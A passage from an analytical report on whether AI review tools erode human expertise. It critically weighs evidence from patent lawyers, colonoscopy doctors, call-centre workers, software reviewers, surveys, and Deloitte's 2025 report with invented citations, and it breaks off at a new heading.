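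These gains rule out the simple theory that using AI makes people worse at whatever they use it for. Someone new to a subject may learn more from a good explanation than from an hour of confusion. Tsipursky suggests that the result depends on what people have to do with the AI's advice, though few of the studies varied this at random. This suggestion fits Bastani's results for the two tools and the theory that people learn from AI feedback when they still do the thinking.

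### Patent lawyers who reviewed a draft without AI

The experiments by Liu, Bastani and Boston Consulting Group tested whether people could solve problems or remember what they had learned, not whether they could find faults in someone else's work. Part of Shen and Tamkin's quiz required developers to identify errors in code, but the code used a library they had only just encountered. A September 2026 experiment by Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, comes much closer to professional review. They studied patent lawyers for three months and then had them correct a flawed patent application without AI.

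A patent application describes an invention and includes "claims", the sentences that define what the patent protects. One careless word can narrow that protection. Lawyers learn to write good claims through years of practice under senior colleagues, much as analysts learn to forecast.

*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the paper, reports that the researchers recruited 133 lawyers from 11 American law firms that regularly write patents for Google. They gave 90 randomly chosen lawyers an unreleased Google writing tool called InFlow to use in their work. The other 43 kept their usual legal software. InFlow could rewrite a sentence on request, add new text, comment on a draft from an editor's or expert's point of view, and check a document for inconsistencies. The last two functions are a form of AI-first review.

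After about 10 days and again after about 90, the lawyers wrote part of a patent for an invented product. The first group could use InFlow. At the 90-day stage, everyone then reviewed an AI-generated patent draft without using AI themselves. The draft contained many errors of substance and style, and the lawyers had to correct five parts of it and write five to ten comments on its strengths and weaknesses. Two patent lawyers from another firm scored each piece of work without knowing who had used the tool.

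| Task | InFlow group compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Drafting with InFlow, day 10 | +0.34 standard deviations |
| Drafting with InFlow, day 90 | +0.38 standard deviations |
| Reviewing without AI, day 90: senior lawyers | +0.45 standard deviations |
| Reviewing without AI, day 90: junior lawyers | no average gain |

While InFlow was on, the juniors' drafts improved more than those of the seniors, who were lawyers with at least seven years in practice. Once it was off, only the seniors reviewed better on average than colleagues who had never used it. Autor and Rodchenko write in Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* that juniors who had used the tool produced both more strong scores and more low ones.

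Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). He said this was because only lawyers who already understood the foundations of the work could use the AI to improve their own skill.

#### How much the lawyers' results can bear

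The first half of Autor's phrase has better support than the second. Only 91 lawyers completed the review task, and just 24 of them were juniors, including 7 who had not had InFlow. Measured in standard deviations, the uncertainty in a simple comparison of 17 juniors with 7 is

√(1/17 + 1/7) ≈ 0.45

and the usual margin of error is about twice that, or 0.9 either way. The juniors could have improved as much as the seniors did, or got worse by the same amount, and the experiment would probably have missed it. "No average gain" here means that nobody knows.

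For the 67 seniors, 22 of whom did not have InFlow, the same calculation gives a margin of about 0.5, slightly more than their estimated gain. The researchers' own analysis may be more precise because it can adjust for differences between firms. Even so, the safest reading is that three months with the tool did not make experienced lawyers much worse at reviewing, and may well have made them better.

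Dropouts are less of a concern than in Liu's first experiment. Among the lawyers, 31% of those with InFlow and 33% of those without did not finish the review task. The remaining lawyers could still differ in how busy or keen they were, but the tool does not seem to have affected the dropout rate.

A starting score would have made the results easier to interpret. The researchers' plan, registered before the results were in, was for the lawyers to review sample drafts in both rounds, and the study could include up to 350 people (Autor, 2025, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*). In Park's account, they reviewed a draft only in the second round. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, but with 7 people in a group, one unusually good reviewer can change the result. Without an earlier score, we also can't tell whether the seniors with InFlow got better over the three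 months or the other seniors got worse.

Two features of the test may have favoured the lawyers with InFlow. On day 90, they had four hours for both the drafting and the review, and they could use AI for the drafting. If it saved them time or effort, they had more left for the review. The faulty draft also came from an AI, and lawyers who had spent three months correcting AI text may have learned the mistakes that AI tends to make. That skill is useful but narrower than professional judgment. A second review task, with a draft by a human junior, would help to show which had improved.

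Google also had an interest in the outcome. Lichtenberg reports that Google ran the study, paid its direct costs and employed all six of Autor's co-authors, and that its representatives still described the paper as Autor's independent research. An outside firm did the scoring blind, which limits how far this interest could have affected the results. Nordqvist (2026) adds in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that the experiment tested one custom tool and that three months is too short to reveal effects on a career. Studies of colonoscopy clinics and of call centres during AI outages measured performance in ordinary work rather than on a set task, but without random assignment.

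#### Drafting with AI is different practice from reviewing after it

The difference between the lawyers' experience and a manager's under AI-first review matters more than any of these flaws. InFlow mainly helped the lawyers write. A lawyer who asks it for a paragraph then has to check whether the paragraph protects the invention and correct it if not. That lawyer may spend more of the day looking for faults than before, and three months of that could easily improve their reviewing.

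By contrast, a manager who receives a deck that an AI has already checked has fewer faults left to find. If skill depends on practice, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators, the lawyer could become a better reviewer over the same three months while the manager becomes a worse one.

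## Studies of workplaces over months and years

No study appears to have tracked how well consultants, analysts or managers judge work on their own after their firm adopts AI-first review. A search of recent preprints found none, though a firm may have run such a test and kept the results private. The best long-run evidence comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel, and it conflicts. After working with AI, doctors in Poland found fewer growths without it than they had before, but doctors in Norway and Japan did not. Call-centre workers seem to have kept some of what they had learned from an AI when the system broke down. A software company doubled its output while people reviewed a shrinking share of the code, but nobody tested whether its reviewers had become worse at finding faults.

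### The nearest studies of office work

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves about how they solve problems with AI, and reports that their skills eroded. By the third wave, 65% treated AI as normal for regular work, up from 19% in the first. But the survey measured skill by how confident participants felt about solving and checking problems, not by how well they did on a test. Someone who has spent months watching a good AI solve problems may feel less able without having lost any skill.

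*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises two studies that measured performance, though not at work. One used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students and estimated that adopting AI raised their homework scores but lowered their closed-book exam scores. The students were still learning, so this result suggests never-skilling more than deskilling. The other study followed people for four weeks and found that their accuracy on new items, tested straight after they had used an AI, declined from week to week. It had no group without AI, so boredom could explain the decline.

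*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), a methods paper, describes the evidence for deskilling as "nascent". It recommends comparing people who have lost access to the AI with people who never had it, as the deskilling formula does. None of the three colonoscopy studies had a group that worked without AI throughout.

### A fall in detection in Poland

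In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths on the bowel wall that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on only some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. Each of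 the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

Before they started using AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 procedures (22.4%). The confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

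On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. Anyone who compared only the days with and without AI would have concluded that the software raised the rate by about 3 points, although both rates were below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI. The warning is still useful for a firm that tests a reviewing tool by switching it on every other week, because the tool will look better than it is if managers review less carefully in the weeks without it.

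### How much of the fall was due to AI

The patients also changed after the AI arrived. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and younger patients have far fewer adenomas. The doctors found an adenoma in 15% of patients under 60 and in 36% of the rest. But a larger share of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas than women, and sedation was used more often. Budzyń and colleagues argue that these two changes should have raised the detection rate. Adjusting for age and sex also made almost no difference to the result.

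Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences, and the reason for the procedure was unknown for 37% of patients. Poland also suspended its national bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, midway through the study, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues list this as a possible source of bias. Zhou thinks some bias from patient differences probably remains.

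The detection rate in procedures done with AI also hints that the patients differed. It was 25.3%, compared with 28.4% without AI in the earlier period. If the software helps at all, either the doctors' skills had declined so much that they found less with AI than they used to find without it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. This evidence is weak because the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

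A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effects of AI from those of anything else that changed that winter. Budzyń and colleagues reply that they kept the window short for this reason, and that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. This is a fair defence against other causes, but it also counts against deskilling. If decades of experience make a skill hard to change in three months, AI should not have reduced it by a fifth in that time either.

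Reduced effort fits the timing better than lost skill does. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. In this report's terms, that would be a loss of willingness, though the paper calls it deskilling. Their study did not record how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. Shorter inspections would have suggested less effort, while inspections of the same length that found less would have suggested lost skill.

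*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* relays another objection, that two secondary outcomes did not significantly decline, which critics find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is weaker for the first outcome, the average number of adenomas found per procedure, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20% is nearly the same proportion as in the main result, but it missed statistical significance (*p* = .071) because the count varies a lot between patients. The second outcome, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was flat at 0.062 and 0.063 per procedure. This is consistent with doctors overlooking small growths but still seeing the obvious ones, and it suggests that the fall did less harm than the headline figure implies. Budzyń and colleagues report these results without discussing the discrepancy.

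The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped by 15 points among the five female doctors and by 3 points among the 14 male doctors, though the men's drop could be chance. Weighted by how many procedures each group did, the five women account for about two thirds of the overall fall. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, but the split shows how heavily the result depends on a few people. Detection also fell furthest at centres that started with high rates, which Budzyń and colleagues accept could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

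In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue instead that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and may put the attention this frees to better use, for instance by exposing more of the bowel wall. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails or misleads. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

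### No clear change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) planned their study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, in advance and followed doctors for longer. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study, so the disagreement is not between rival groups of researchers. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after it had been removed. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

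| | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. Most of the improvement that seemed to remain after the AI was removed came from a change in who did the procedures. Three of those seven doctors did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates, so the better detectors counted for more in the final figure. When each doctor was compared with their own earlier results, the odds of finding a polyp were almost unchanged.

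Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they saw neither deskilling nor upskilling. Their figures still leave room for a fair amount of either. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio (the odds of finding a polyp after AI divided by the odds before it) was 0.93, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, the odds would have gone from 28.3/71.7, or 0.395, to

0.395 × 0.76 = 0.300

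which corresponds to a detection rate of 0.300/1.300, or about 23%. The study therefore can't rule out a loss of 5 percentage points among experienced doctors, or a gain of 2 or 3. For the less experienced group, anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of nearly 7 is compatible with the data.

The Polish odds ratio was 0.69, with a margin of error from 0.53 to 0.89, so the two studies' ranges overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. The two estimates are about 1.8 standard errors apart, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chance could explain why one study found a loss and the other did not, and both results are consistent with a true loss of a few points.

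The time between phases makes the results harder to interpret for the less experienced doctors. Their procedures in the last phase took place, on average, 17 months after those in the first. Doctors at that stage normally improve with practice, so an unchanged rate could hide never-skilling.

### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covered three years at one Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked how detection changed over time. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved even in the rooms without AI, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

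An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called the result reassuring but noted that the team included developers of the AI system. The study also excluded procedures by novices. Over three years, doctors could improve for many other reasons, such as better equipment or feedback on their results, and that improvement could hide a modest loss from AI.

Henry and East (2026) later pointed out, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, that doctors had found significantly more invasive cancers and large adenomas in the rooms without AI. They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers answered that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI, 16 with it) and that differences between the patients were a more likely cause. They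 may well be right, but that explanation weakens their own study, because if matching left the two groups so different in cancers, readers have less reason to trust the matching in the study's other comparisons.

The distraction theory would matter in an office too. A manager could spend an hour on thirty formatting errors listed in an AI report and miss the subsidy problem they would otherwise have noticed.

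### Why the three studies may disagree

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures without AI took place | on days when the AI was off | after the AI had gone | in rooms without AI |
| Period | about 6 months | about 3½ years | 3 years |
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of mixed experience | no novices |
| What counted as a find | any adenoma | any polyp of 5 mm or more | any adenoma |
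| Detection without AI | fell | no clear change | held or rose |

Pedersen and colleagues think that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have carried over habits from those days, while the Norwegians had lost access altogether and had to search properly again. On this view, the effect is real but fades once the AI is gone. However, the Japanese doctors also moved between rooms with and without AI, and their detection did not decline. Unless something else protected them, timing can't fully explain the difference.

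The studies also counted different growths, which may matter as much. A doctor whose attention slips will probably miss the smallest growths first, and the Norwegian measure excluded any under 5 millimetres. The Polish study included small adenomas, and its figure for advanced adenomas did not fall.

The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied little on the AI, in which case losing it would have made little difference to them. Their detection did not improve with the AI on, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been averse to using it; a few found its sound signal disturbing. The Norwegian doctors had also agreed to take part in a study of their own detection rates, which may have kept them alert, while the Polish researchers collected their data from records afterwards.

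Together, the studies make it unlikely that a few months of working with AI permanently takes away a large part of an experienced doctor's ability. They do not rule out a loss of a few points, or a habit of searching less carefully on days when the AI is off.

### From polyps to slides

A colonoscopy is like a review because the doctor searches mostly healthy tissue for a few faults that nobody has pointed out. In either job, people can start waiting for the software's mark instead of searching. If that happened to Polish doctors who had done thousands of procedures, it could happen to a manager who has an AI report for most decks but occasionally has to read one without it.

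Reviewing skill could decline more in an office than it did in a clinic, because managers may lose more practice than doctors do. When software marks a polyp, the doctor still sees it, judges it and usually removes it, so the doctor sees at least as many polyps as before. Under AI-first review, the analyst may have fixed the clashing growth rates before the manager opens the battery deck. The doctor also has to guide the camera along the whole bowel whatever the software marks, but a manager can skip 37 of 40 slides.

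The kind of judgment differs as well. Spotting a polyp means recognising a familiar shape in a moving picture. Finding two growth rates that disagree is a similar task, but asking whether a subsidised market is a fair guide is closer to making a diagnosis, and people may rely on AI quite differently for that. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of medical trials, found that AI improved detection in breast screening and colonoscopy. In the review's only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 can hardly have been copying it, since copying would have raised their scores. The Boston Consulting Group consultants, by contrast, followed GPT-4 when it misread their clothing case, so results on polyps are a poor guide to how managers will treat an AI's reasoning.

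Medicine can also detect a decline that a consultancy would miss. A laboratory can confirm each adenoma, and clinics do hundreds of procedures in a few months. Suppose a manager reviews 30 decks a year and finds a serious flaw in 28% of them. The margin of error for the change from one year to the next would be about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.28 × 0.72 / 30) ≈ 0.23

or 23 percentage points either way. A fall as large as the Polish one would be invisible, and no laboratory would tell the firm how many flaws the decks had contained. The firm would need decks with planted errors to find out.

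### Call-centre workers when the AI broke down

The evidence is more encouraging for people who are still learning a job. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers during the rollout of an AI that suggested replies in live chats. Workers with the AI solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled gained the most, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

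Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied how people worked when the AI failed, which sometimes happened for minutes or hours at a time. During these outages, workers who had had the AI for only a month were not much faster than before they first got it, but those who had had it for three months were clearly faster. Neither group had any help from the AI during an outage, so the difference suggests that workers had learned something lasting.

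The gains during outages appeared among workers who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start. Those who had mostly ignored the suggestions showed no improvement, even after months of access. This fits the idea that people learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. But the workers chose how closely to follow the AI, and those who followed it may have been more eager to learn.

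The size of the effect is doubtful. Compared with chats before the AI arrived, chats were 10% to 15% shorter with the AI running and 15% to 25% shorter during outages. Learning can't explain why workers would save more time without the AI than with it. The outage figures are imprecise, and customers' problems may have been different at those times. The researchers could see how long each of these chats took, but not whether the worker had solved the problem. Tsipursky rightly treats the outage evidence as less conclusive than a long randomised test would be.

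The less experienced Norwegian doctors, by contrast, kept no measurable part of their gain after the AI was removed. The kind of help may explain the difference. Workers can reuse the wording of a suggested reply, but a box around a polyp doesn't teach a doctor how to search for the next one. No study has tested this explanation. If it is right, AI reviewers that explain what is wrong with a slide would be preferable to those that only mark it.

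An analyst whose drafts come back with comments is much like the call-centre novice, except that feedback from clients arrives much more slowly. The manager is more like the top performers, who had little to learn from a system that passed on the habits of people like them. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, in which the lowest-rated customer-service staff gained most from an AI assistant. When top performers used it, more of their customers had to contact the company again straight away. The experiment did not test how well staff performed once they no longer had the assistant.

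### A software company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of AI review spreading through a workplace comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company, and 196,212 proposed changes to its code, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI.

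| | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share of changes reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share of changes reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

AI did not necessarily cause all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimated the gain from using AI at roughly 1.5 times. The strain on reviewers is clearer. The total number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company dealt with the extra reviews mostly by giving them to AI, and late in the period it began to accept some changes with only the AI's approval.

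The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence about the quality of the review system as a whole, because reversals would probably have risen if the AI reviewers had been letting through many obvious faults.

Less obvious faults could still have increased. Developers reverse a change only when someone notices the problem and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. The reversal rate would therefore not reflect a design that will be hard to maintain in three years, or the software equivalent of the subsidy mistake. With three times as many changes, a steady reversal rate also means nearly three times as many reversals.

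None of this measures reviewers' unaided skill, because improvements in the AI can mask a decline in that skill. He and colleagues never tested what the company's reviewers could find without the AI.

Their figures do provide some evidence about practice, which skill depends on. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the order, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore got no less practice at written criticism, although it covered a much smaller share of the code. Nor did they give AI-written changes less scrutiny, as these drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same developer in the same month and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to release. The decline in human review came mainly from changes that no person reviewed.

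One company with an unlimited budget for AI tools may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that work on AI and found a milder pattern. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The large drop in human review was among heavily automated contributors ("fleet operators" in the paper), from about 50% of their changes to under 30%.

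A software company could test its human reviewers' unaided skill without much extra work. Its AI reviewers presumably break down now and then, as the call centre's system did. The company could compare what people catch during those outages with its records of what the same people caught in 2024, before most of them used AI.

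## Surveys, interviews and reported failures

Few firms have published tests of how well their reviewers work without AI, so much of the public argument relies on workers' accounts of themselves and on failures reported in the news. In surveys and interviews, people who trust AI more report thinking less critically about its output, and many professionals fear losing their skills, but none of this research measured whether anyone had lost skills. The failure with the fullest public record involves a report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government in 2025. That record is good evidence that people skipped basic checks, but weak evidence that they had forgotten how to do them.

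### How workers described their own critical thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey that bears most directly on critical thinking at work. Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people, recruited online, who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week. Each participant described three tasks they had done with it, which produced 936 usable examples.

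For each task, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they had thought critically, and then explained their answer. They also rated whether the AI had made six mental activities, from recalling facts to evaluating quality, easier or harder.

A "yes" could mean very different things. A teacher noticed that an AI-generated picture for a lesson on handwashing had no soap dispensers, and changed the prompt. A nurse compared an AI-written leaflet for diabetic patients with the hospital's guidelines. Lee and colleagues give both as examples of critical thinking, but only the nurse did anything like a professional review.

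Participants answered yes for 59% of the tasks. Their answers depended on their confidence in the AI and in themselves, each rated on a five-point scale. The published coefficient for confidence in the AI is −0.69, so each extra point multiplied the odds of a "yes" by *e*^−0.69, or about 0.50. One extra point would cut a 60% chance of answering yes to 43%.

| One more point of confidence in | Odds of a "yes" | A 60% chance becomes |
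|---|---|---|
| the AI's ability to do the task | × 0.50 | 43% |
| one's own ability to do it without AI | × 1.30 | 66% |
| one's own ability to evaluate the AI's output | × 1.36 | 67% |

This pattern fits the theory of automation complacency. But causation could also run the other way, because someone who checks an AI's answer closely and finds mistakes will lose confidence in the AI. High confidence may also be deserved. Fifty-five participants mentioned tasks too trivial to need critical thinking, such as writing social media posts, and it may be sensible not to check those closely.

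Other participants gave less reassuring reasons. A sales representative with a daily quota used AI to save time and had little time left to think about the result. Someone who wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT left the checking to another part of the team. Only 11 people gave a reason like the marketer's, but it matters in a review chain, where an analyst can rely on the manager to find mistakes while the manager relies on the AI.

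### From producing work to checking it

Participants generally found that thinking took less effort with AI. This was true least often for evaluation, the activity closest to review, which took less effort in 55% of the examples and more in 16%. The other five activities took less effort in 69% to 79%.

Lee and colleagues conclude from the written answers that AI moves people's effort from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing a task to supervising it. For example, a lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws for a case noticed that AI tends to make things up and that checking its answers by hand took valuable time. The shift is uneven, since 111 participants mentioned that AI made information easier to find but only 56 mentioned extra work in verifying it. These counts are a rough guide, because people may have written about whatever struck them most.

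If workers do spend more of the day checking, they may get better at it, as the experienced patent lawyers perhaps did. But AI-first review would leave them less to check. The survey included tasks in which people asked an AI to check something, but Lee and colleagues analysed them together with other kinds of advice, so their results don't show how people think when an AI reviews first.

A survey taken at one moment can't show a decline in critical thinking. Everyone Lee and colleagues surveyed used AI, and nobody reported how often they had thought critically before using it. A participant who now thinks critically on 60% of tasks may have done the same in 2019. Lee and colleagues did not test anyone's work, and they acknowledge that participants sometimes confused putting in less effort with thinking less critically. They make no claim about cause. Jolakoski and colleagues think early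 research on AI and thinking does not establish a decline that persists after people stop using the AI.

### Recruiters who worked from an AI's criteria

Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 American recruiters who had used generative AI in hiring. Their paper, *Resume-ing Control* (2026), reports that the recruiters generally felt that they made the decisions, but that many had let an AI write the job description, interview questions and scoring criteria, or summarise the interviews.

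A recruitment director with 27 years' experience said that their team had scored candidates using criteria that an AI had written and nobody had reviewed. The seventh criterion did not belong on the list, but the team had not noticed it and later asked whether they should have asked candidates about it. According to Surati and colleagues, the mistake led to inappropriate rankings. Elsewhere in the interview, the director said that the team did not have to do "too much" to material the AI had produced.

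An AI that writes the review checklist influences judgment more subtly than one that gives a score to anchor on. Suppose its checklist for the battery deck covers arithmetic, sources and formatting, but not whether the comparison market is fair. A manager who never sees an AI verdict could work through every item carefully and still miss the subsidy. The manager's judgment would be independent by this report's definition, even though the AI had decided what the manager looked for.

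People's sense of control did not reliably reflect how much they checked. One recruiter advanced AI-approved candidates "almost blindly" but still felt in control because responsibility remained with the recruiter. Another saw no need to double-check the candidates the AI had filtered out. If a firm asked these recruiters whether a human made its hiring decisions, they would probably say yes in good faith.

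#### Fear of working without AI

A recruiter with one year of experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT, fearing a point where "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT". Another recruiter, who used AI to write screening questions about unfamiliar technologies, admitted to "just reading from a prompter" and believed proper training would have taught them far more.

Surati and colleagues call this deskilling and consider it particularly severe among juniors. "Never-skilling" better describes someone a year into the job who may never have done it without AI. The comparison between juniors and seniors also relies on very few people, since only two participants reported two years of experience or less, and six did not report theirs. Some of the other evidence concerns willingness rather than ability. A chief executive who said of reviewing résumés by hand, "I'm not going to read that", may still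 be able to read them.

Several recruiters had also learned from using AI. One with 15 years' experience used ChatGPT to write complicated Excel formulas and explain why they failed, and could now use a standard lookup function alone. Nobody tested this, but a specific skill is more persuasive evidence than a general feeling of improvement. Others used AI to understand the technologies in a job description, which helped them talk to candidates. None of these examples involved getting better at judging candidates.

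Some recruiters had come to rely more on their own judgment because they believed applicants were using AI to produce perfect-looking résumés. They went by gut instinct and whether someone seemed to fit the company's culture, which Surati and colleagues warn could increase bias. A manager who stops trusting polished slide decks might similarly judge the analyst's manner instead of the analysis.

The interviews can't establish how common any of this is. The researchers contacted 560 people on LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, then found three more through personal contacts. They also worded a question to make deskilling easier to admit, which probably produced franker answers but may have encouraged some people to agree.

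### Health workers' fear and what it measures

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported in June 2026 that 70% of American nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. The figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), for which Ipsos surveyed 203 physicians and 152 nurses online between March 11 and 14. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, a medical reference service, so it has a commercial interest in clinicians preferring specialist sources to general chatbots.

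The question printed above the results, "How concerned are you about deskilling?", does not specify whose skills. A doctor could report concern while thinking of colleagues, trainees or medicine in twenty years. In the same survey, 68% of patients were concerned too, and they can't have been worrying about their own clinical skills. The published chart also does not separate mild from serious concern.

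With samples of this size, the seven-point gap between doctors and nurses could be due to chance alone. Many of the doctors were also fairly new to using AI regularly, since the share who used it at work at least weekly had risen from 38% to 74% in a year.

Clinicians expressed confidence as well as fear of deskilling. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 73% were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. These are self-reports. The studies that measured doctors' performance, in colonoscopy, had conflicting results on whether it fell.

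Wording also affects the results of another survey. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* reports that 88% of doctors were at least mildly apprehensive about AI-related skill loss. When asked about current medical students and residents, 70% were "very" or "somewhat" concerned. The second question is about never-skilling, which doctors who teach may be well placed to notice.

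Scientific American also describes a 2018 study of apparent skill loss among office workers. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues followed accountants who had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they no longer had the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is closer to evidence of deskilling than any opinion poll, and accountants now use AI-first review. But they had lost routine procedures after ten years or more, not the kind of judgment that a manager uses on a deck.

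### A survey of errors in financial firms

Workers can also report on errors, though they may be guessing. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, describes a September survey by Macabacus, which sells productivity software to finance teams. Macabacus surveyed its own 75,000 users, and 62% of those who answered believed that an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Randall does not give the number of respondents or the exact wording of the question.

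The headline goes beyond the survey's findings. The survey counted people's beliefs, and several respondents could work at the same firm or have the same error in mind. Errors also counted if they reached only an internal decision-maker and never went to a client.

The 62% includes respondents who answered "probably, but no one noticed", a suspicion that nobody can confirm. Randall writes that 46% of the 62% chose this answer, which would mean about 33% of all respondents gave a firmer one. If Macabacus meant 46% of all respondents, only 16% did. Either way, the survey has no figure for errors before firms used AI, and its sponsor sells tools to the people it surveyed. The results give firms a reason to check their own client work for errors, but can't be used to estimate how many they will find.

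### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the accounting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte's final report is dated July 4, 2025, and the department published it that month.

Deloitte's report cited two nonexistent works by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them six times with various page numbers. It also cited a nonexistent report by a Swedish professor, Björn Regnell, and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. It attributed a quotation to a Federal Court judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case about an earlier scheme of automated welfare debts, but the judge had not written those words. The report cited two paragraphs of the court order that did not exist and misspelled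 the judge's name.

Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors and alerted the press. On August 22, after a journalist's enquiry, the department asked Deloitte for an explanation. Deloitte replied that evening that the errors were limited to footnotes and the reference list. It replaced all six citations of the invented Crawford book with a single real chapter that Crawford had co-written, and gave no page numbers. It is therefore doubtful that Deloitte's staff had drawn the six points from either source. Five days later, the journalist asked about the invented quotation, which was in the body of the report.

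#### What Deloitte had used AI for

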